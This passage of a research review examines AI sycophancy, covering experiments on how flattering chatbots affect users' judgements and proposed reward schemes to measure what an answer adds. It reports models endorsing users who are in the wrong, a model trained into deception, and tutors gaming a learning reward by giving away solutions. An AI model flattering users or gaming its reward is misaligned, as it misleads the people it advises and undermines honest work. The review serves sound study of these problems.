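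The developer could then train each copy separately on two sets of preference comparisons, one ordinary and one in which the preferred answer never agrees with a mistaken user. This would show how much direct training on people's preferences adds. None of these studies has tried the whole combination.

If the example answers already contain sycophancy, better preference data alone may not remove it. To prevent it, a developer would also have to check which models wrote the examples.

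### What happens when an assistant knows the user

An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training if it receives information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for an invented user and designed to tempt the assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Without information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points.

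| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation about personal matters, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase.

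How users wrote mattered even more. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who invited criticism.

The cause is clearer here than in the comparisons between training stages, because each model answered the same messages with and without the profile. The size of the effect in real use is less certain. A language model wrote each message to exploit a trait of the invented user, such as their politics or professional pride, and the profile stated that trait. Real profiles are usually less relevant to the question. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad increase.

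None of the messages contained a claim the grader would count as valid, so the experiment can't show whether a profile also makes models agree more readily with users who are right, or helps them give more useful answers. For example, knowing that a user is a nurse could let an assistant skip the basics and explain a drug interaction the nurse has missed.

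## What users choose and what they gain or lose

An assistant's agreement matters mainly because of its effect on the user. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave people chatbots that varied in agreeableness and measured the effects. The results seem to conflict, since agreeable advice made people surer that they were right in a quarrel in one set of experiments but made their decisions less one-sided in another.

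### 49% or 49 percentage points?

The most widely reported number comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They tested 11 language models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Scientific American took this to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

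The 49 is almost certainly in percentage points. For one set of 3,027 requests for advice, the paper gives the human rate as 39% and labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference is 48, so the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time. A relative increase of 48% would have put them at only 58%. The Decoder also reads the chart in percentage points. The 49 may be the average for the paper's three sets of prompts, which are 48, 51 and 47.

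The 51 comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and her co-authors used only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate is zero by construction. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models could reply only with a verdict for or against the poster. Random guessing would therefore have scored 50%. The 47 comes from statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and has no human rate to compare it with.

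The rates for the advice requests and the harmful acts also count only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user did, which leaves out most of the models' answers. The typical model gave 885 such answers to the 3,027 advice requests. At a rate of 87%, it would have explicitly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its answers. But when the models took a clear position, they sided with the user far more often than people did.

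### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community that the poster was wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

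The table shows the average rating with the agreeing version minus the average with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

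Repairing the relationship meant things like apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI or making it sound less friendly didn't weaken its effect on these judgements.

These effects are large for a single reply or conversation, but they measure the difference between two opposite kinds of advice. If the participants in the live chat would have rated themselves halfway between the two groups without any advice, half of the 1.04 points would come from the disapproving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

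It is also unclear who was better off. In the imagined disputes, the agreeing reply contradicted the community's verdict, so it probably misled people. In the live chats, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with a second pass over its replies to remove any affirming language. In an experiment on 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as thinking you are right, so this doesn't contradict the *Science* results.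 It does suggest that the disapproving chatbot accounted for a good part of the difference in those results.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of thirty. These included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, deciding how much to give a stranger, and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

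Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first spent about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot resembled products like ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning. Every participant went through all three conditions, on different decisions.

Suppose some people lean towards giving a stranger a lot and others towards giving little. If the chatbot encourages both leanings, the two groups' final choices should move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the groups' choices in standard deviations of the choices people make alone.

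| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in error on questions with a right answer | – | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 |
| Change in certainty on those questions | – | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Change in certainty on all other decisions | – | +0.12 | +0.19 |

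The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and flattered users in all thirty tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. About 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged.

Part of the narrowing may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who already favoured one could only keep it or switch. When the researchers replaced those choices with how sure people were, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.13 instead of about 0.21, which is still statistically significant.

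A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because someone who wants to be generous gains nothing from being talked into giving less. But seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. This direct measure of marginal value shows a small but real gain from a chatbot that mostly took the user's side.

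### Why agreeable advice could still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the information in the advice outweighed the agreement. Although 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's side, 38% opposed it. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought of the main reasons for it and is more likely to have missed a reason against it. An opposing argument is therefore more likely to be new to the user than a supporting one, which often repeats what they already had in mind.

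Two conversations from the experiment show how this can happen. Three players each have $3 and can put any of it into a shared fund, which grows by 20% and is then split equally. One participant was leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot said this made sense and worked out that each dollar contributed would bring back only 40 cents, but it also pointed out that the group would gain and suggested a moderate amount. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning got the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their caution and never mentioned the group's gain. That participant contributed nothing. Two conversations aren't proof, but across all the tasks, the gap narrowed less where the chatbot's arguments were more one-sided.

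The researchers suggest two further reasons why the opposing arguments were so influential. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and people may have learned to discount praise from a chatbot. The experiment doesn't show how much either contributed.

The result counts against some other explanations. If people had simply reacted against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more than the ordinary one, but it narrowed it less. Extra time to think can't fully explain the result either, because conversations with both versions lasted three minutes on average and only the ordinary version had much effect on people.

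Conlon and Schwardmann also point to the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the chatbot informative. This part of their argument is less convincing, because people can feel surer without having learned more. The more sycophantic version raised certainty by at least as much on questions with a right answer, and by significantly more on the other decisions, even though it offered fewer opposing arguments and, if anything, reduced errors less.

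Another result, which the paper discusses only briefly, is closer to what critics of sycophancy fear. The researchers asked people how confident they were about the broad direction of the right choice, such as whether to give more or less than half. Compared with no conversation, the more sycophantic chatbot moved the two groups' confidence 0.12 standard deviations further apart, though their choices hardly changed. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect.

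### Personal disputes and practical decisions

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. An ordinary chatbot could leave someone slightly less one-sided than they would have been alone, but still much surer of themselves than if it had told them they were wrong. In both studies, more agreement moved people towards the view they started with.

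The subject probably matters too. On a financial question, a chatbot can flatter the user and still add something useful, such as calculating the return on a contribution or explaining a tax schedule. When the user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot usually has only one person's account. It can still ask how the other person sees things, but Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeing chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If the advice contains little besides agreement, the user gets little to make up for the flattery.

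Conlon and Schwardmann's data can't settle whether moral questions are different. In the eight tasks that involved moral or social concerns, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07. These tasks also concerned strangers or policies, where participants have much less pride at stake than in a fight with a sister. The researchers say that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved.

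PsyPost describes experiments in which Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss gun control and other divisive political issues with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. Another group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but it was one-sided facts that made people's views more extreme. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbots in this work had no effect on political attitudes. Whether an assistant flatters people could therefore be separate from whether it misleads them.

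### Liking an answer and gaining from it

The rate at which a model endorses users' actions and the share of its arguments that support their leaning both measure match. Quality ratings show whether people like a match. Of the results so far, only the drop in errors compared with no advice shows directly that people gained something.

People often like answers that agree with them. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. After the live chats, they trusted the agreeing chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described it as objective or honest. If an answer makes someone less likely to apologise when they should, a high quality rating rewards a harmful answer.

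Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rate several kinds of support. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for understanding them, recognising their strengths and giving them certainty. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. So the people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more supported without feeling better informed. The study didn't test what either group had learned.

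In a further experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked a chatbot that challenged them were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

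Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They wanted to use the same chatbot again about 65% of the time. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, but that difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Their answers had a small chance of taking effect, since the researchers carried out the choice for 1% of participants, whereas the *Science* participants only predicted what they would do.

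The three sets of results are consistent if people's liking for agreement levels off as chatbots become more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality and challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want. But the topics also differed, and someone choosing an investment may want less reassurance than someone describing a failing friendship. No single experiment has tested the whole range of agreement on both kinds of question.

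If liking does level off, training on preference data would do little to make an already agreeable assistant either more or less agreeable, even if users would learn more from a more critical one.

### After two or three weeks

A single conversation can't show whether agreement becomes harmful or tiresome with repetition. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group only filled in surveys at the start and end. The researchers picked topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do harm.

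People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale.

They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is the clearest sign of a loss that users wouldn't notice when they rate a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary relationships seem worse by comparison.

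The evidence for that loss is thin. The difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one the study was mainly designed to test. The study found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong. The results suggest that the neutral chatbot was better for people's satisfaction than the sycophantic one, but people who used the sycophantic one might still have been better off than with no chatbot. The control group could help settle this, but the paper's main comparisons are with the neutral chatbot.

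UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of three groups of new university students. One group texted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen and validate feelings like a caring friend. Another texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and the third, a simple control, wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All of them completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

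The students who used Sam reported less negative mood. But 404 Media reports that loneliness fell significantly only among those who texted with another student, although people in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day. The study didn't test a less agreeable version of Sam, so it can't show whether validation was the problem. A rating taken after each chat would probably have made Sam look like a success, because the chats improved the students' mood.

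## Rewarding what an answer adds

A rating after each chat shows how much the user liked the chat. To reward marginal value instead, a developer needs to measure what the answer changed.

### Paying for a change of belief

An answer that leaves a belief exactly where it was has taught the user nothing about that claim, so the simplest idea is to reward an assistant for how far it moves the user. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Steck used to compare genre shares, can measure this too. If *p* is the probability the user gives to a possibility after the answer and *q* is the probability before it, then

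belief change = sum over the possibilities of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

The user is 70% sure of X and trusts the assistant to be right 90% of the time. If X is true, a correct "yes" moves the user to about 95%, which scores 0.955 × ln(0.955 ÷ 0.7) + 0.045 × ln(0.045 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.21. A misleading "no" moves the user to about 21% and scores about 0.52. The wrong answer scores more than twice as much because the user didn't expect it.

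Scoring against the truth reverses the order:

accuracy gain = ln(probability given to the truth after the answer) − ln(probability given to it before)

The correct "yes" now scores ln(0.955 ÷ 0.7), or about +0.31, and the misleading "no" scores about −1.22.

Belief change is a reasonable measure, since the two scores have the same average for an honest assistant whose user draws the right conclusions. The averages differ once the assistant is trained to give the answers that score best. The table gives the average scores over 100 cases, 70 of them with X true, for a user who trusts every assistant equally.

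| Assistant | Belief change | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 90% of the time | 0.32 | +0.32 |
| Always agrees | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| Always contradicts | 0.52 | −0.56 |

So rewarding belief change would produce an assistant that disagrees too readily instead of one that agrees too readily. An assistant could also talk the user down from 70% to 21% and then back up to 70%, earning about 1.09 for no net change in belief. Under the accuracy score, the loss and the gain from these two shifts cancel out.

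The recommender equivalent is maximal marginal relevance (MMR) with λ at 0, which picks whatever differs most from the items already listed, even if nobody wants it. An assistant also has an incentive to persuade, because a user who doubts an answer hardly changes their beliefs. The reward therefore favours surprising, persuasive claims, whether or not they are true.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

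The logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the true outcome is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the real chances. If X is true 70% of the time, a user who stays at 70% scores −0.61 on average, while a user pushed to 95% by empty reassurance scores −0.93.

Accuracy gain can be positive even when the information has no value for the user's decision. For example, the assistant that was right 65% of the time had an average accuracy gain of about 0.04 but never changed the user's $1 bet. However, a developer rarely knows what decision a user faces, so accuracy gain is a reasonable substitute for the value of information.

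*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama 2 model with this kind of reward. The first stage taught it to express confidence, by having it write many answers to the same question and then imitate summaries that included how often each claim came up. In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph about a trivia topic, and another model read the paragraph and gave probabilities for the answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the right answer.

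The trained model wrote sentences like "I estimate with 75% confidence that…". Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did with a version trained only to get facts right, and their accuracy was similar or higher. This held for human readers on trivia questions and simulated readers on science questions.

However, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. The score therefore can't show whether a paragraph gives a particular user new information or repeats what they know. To reward marginal value, the developer would have to ask readers for a forecast before and after the answer, and let them use their own knowledge both times.

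The bigger limitation is that somebody has to know the right answer. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but a question about whether to leave a job doesn't. If the developer uses raters' opinions instead, the reward can again favour whatever the raters already believe.

### When nobody has the answers

One substitute for an answer key is a comparison with other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a method called peer prediction. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the "expert", tries to predict one of the answers before and after seeing another. The answer it sees gets this score:

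ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability of the other answer)

An answer scores about zero if the expert would have expected it whatever the truth was, as with automatic agreement. An honest answer from a well-informed model helps more, because knowing the solution to a tricky problem makes it easier to guess what others will say about it, including their mistakes.

An 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness when it was trained to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, even when the expert was about 60 times smaller. An ordinary language-model judge worked less well, and it did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

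Peer prediction resembles collaborative filtering, which uses agreement between people instead of facts about the items. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are a stable best strategy if all the models start with the same expectations, and approximately so if the pool of models is large and varied enough. But honest answers can still be wrong, and peer prediction has a weakness similar to collaborative filtering's: if most of the models learned the same misconception, an answer that repeats it will help predict the others.

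### Waiting for the outcome

For some questions, the right answer becomes clear later. Liang and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on later ratings, and the second left customers much better off. Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulated the outcomes. A simulated customer talked to the assistant and decided what to buy, then a language model worked out whether the product met the customer's needs. The customer rated the assistant only after that.

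The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because its prediction of the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a television's resolution. The researchers also tried the method on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Training on immediate ratings again reduced the real benefit to simulated users, while training on simulated outcomes increased it.

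A film service does something similar when it learns from ratings given after the film instead of clicks on the poster. But people don't rate films they never watched, and the shopping trial had the same gap. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing further. So an assistant that talked someone out of a suitable television would probably not have been penalized.

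Persuasion could also affect the delayed rating. The customer still remembers the conversation, and the theory behind the method assumes the customer's preferences are fixed. An assistant might therefore earn a good rating by convincing someone who wanted 8K resolution that it never mattered. The trial couldn't detect this because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement.

### Scoring the whole conversation

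A question such as "Who is going to read this?" may look unhelpful by itself but save an hour of rewriting. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reward is the average of

success at the task − penalty for length + a language model's rating of the interaction

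They trained a small Llama model this way and tested it with simulated users. On hard maths problems, the original model reached the right answer in 11.0% of conversations, and instructing it to ask more questions raised that to 12.5%. The best trained version reached 16.5%, and its conversations were about 30% shorter than the original model's. The instructed version sometimes asked for clarification when nothing was unclear. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

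This is like the restaurant plan in the section on satiation, where a slightly worse second dinner made the third one better. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) makes the link directly by applying a bandit method to conversations. It scores each reply and, separately, the user's satisfaction with all five turns, although language models supply both scores.

A new risk is that an assistant may learn to prolong conversations if the reward includes how engaging they are. *CollabLLM* discourages this with a length penalty but caps it at 1, so once the penalty reaches the cap, further text doesn't increase it.

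Users' own ratings may not be much of a safeguard. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters and low-rated ones 1,275. But the overall correlation between length and rating was only 0.07, so length explained very little of the variation in ratings.

### Paying for what the user learned

Tutoring is the easiest setting for measuring what someone gained, because a tutor can test the student. The reward in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) depends on how often a simulated student solves a problem after discussing it with the tutor. The tutor could raise that rate most easily by giving the student the answer, so the method subtracts a penalty when any of its judges rejects the teaching.

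Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. Their simulated student discusses one problem with the tutor and then attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story. During the test, the student can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The reward compares the share of correct attempts with the share before any tutoring:

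learning gain = (share correct after − share correct before) ÷ (1 − share correct before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, half of the possible improvement. If the student gets worse, the reward is just the drop in score.

As expected, this test removed the benefit of giving answers away, but the tutor kept giving them away because there was no penalty. A tutor trained on the learning gain alone gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding a rule that withheld the reward if the tutor gave away the solution or made a factual error cut this to 31%. The rule improved the teaching according to separate evaluations, but the student's learning gain was almost the same (0.25 compared with 0.23).

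Tutors that gave away the solution in 83–93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. The gain on a before-and-after test therefore includes progress that the student might have made alone. This is similar to the banana problem in recommender systems, where a recommendation gets credit for a purchase the shopper would have made anyway. To choose tutors by their incremental effect, a developer could let another copy of the student practise without a tutor for the same number of turns, then subtract that copy's gain.

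The reward also doesn't count benefits that appear after the test. During training, the largest tutor increased how often it asked students to justify their reasoning from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves. But it stopped setting independent work, which helps over many problems rather than within one.

### Guessing what the user knows

A learning reward can be no more accurate than its model of the learner. The student in *The Assistance Dilemma* was a fixed language model, which makes real mistakes but doesn't forget or get discouraged as people do.

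*StudentSim* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train chess tutors with two different simulated students, and competitive chess players judged the tutors' advice. When GPT-5.4 played the student, the tutor's advice was less accurate and contained far more severe errors than that of a tutor trained without reinforcement learning. Using a simulator trained to behave like a student produced a better tutor than both the GPT-5.4 version and the one without reinforcement learning.

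An assistant can ask a real user what they know. *RPS* (2026) trains a system to choose questions by rewarding it for how much each reply improves the accuracy of its estimate of the user's hidden information. Calculating this reward requires knowing the hidden information during training. The reward is also for what the assistant learns, so the user may answer several questions before getting anything in return.

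Other "information gain" rewards measure the model's own progress toward the correct answer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) applies the accuracy-gain formula from earlier in this section to the model's belief in the right answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards each reasoning step for bringing the model closer to the correct answer. These methods may make a model better informed, but they don't measure whether the user learned anything.

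### Rebalancing the preference data

A developer can also keep ordinary preference training and change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, what it concerns and how open the user seems to disagreement, then reweighting them so that training doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They haven't tested this. The right weights would differ between datasets, because the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points between low-stakes and high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

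Like Herlocker and colleagues' correction for popularity, this removes a general bias in the data but doesn't measure what an item or answer adds for one person.

Data can also look balanced and still cause sycophancy. In the preference data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, Blank and colleagues found agreement in 5.93% of the chosen answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. This dataset would have passed an audit for agreement. Rebalancing also would not remove the sycophancy that a model already has before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traces most of the sycophancy in its three models to the original training on text and the training on example answers combined.

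Overcorrecting could produce an assistant that contradicts people for no reason. To prevent this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) builds two comparisons from every trivia question, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right, so a model that always disagreed would fail half of them.

That works only if the developer knows who is right. For personal quarrels, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, have the model predict who else the situation affects. The model writes ten possible answers, then predicts whether each of those people, and the user, would accept them. Answers that it predicts everyone would accept become the preferred ones. If a researcher asks about using AI to write conference reviews, for example, the people affected include researchers whose papers are under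 review.

On Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster, this training reduced how often the model sided with the poster from 75.0% to 34.1%. But it also made the model more likely to blame posters whom the community had cleared. The trained model sometimes replied as if it were someone else in the dispute and described its own hurt feelings, until an extra round of training stopped it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried training a model to be neutral. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, that model said the user's feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating.

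A lower sycophancy score can also reflect stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested how often models changed their answers when someone suggested another one. The suggestion was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even when the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus adopted only 27% of them, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

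Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in accepted corrections were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models), so a developer who rewards disagreement would also need to count missed corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader could help because it counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate kind of error.
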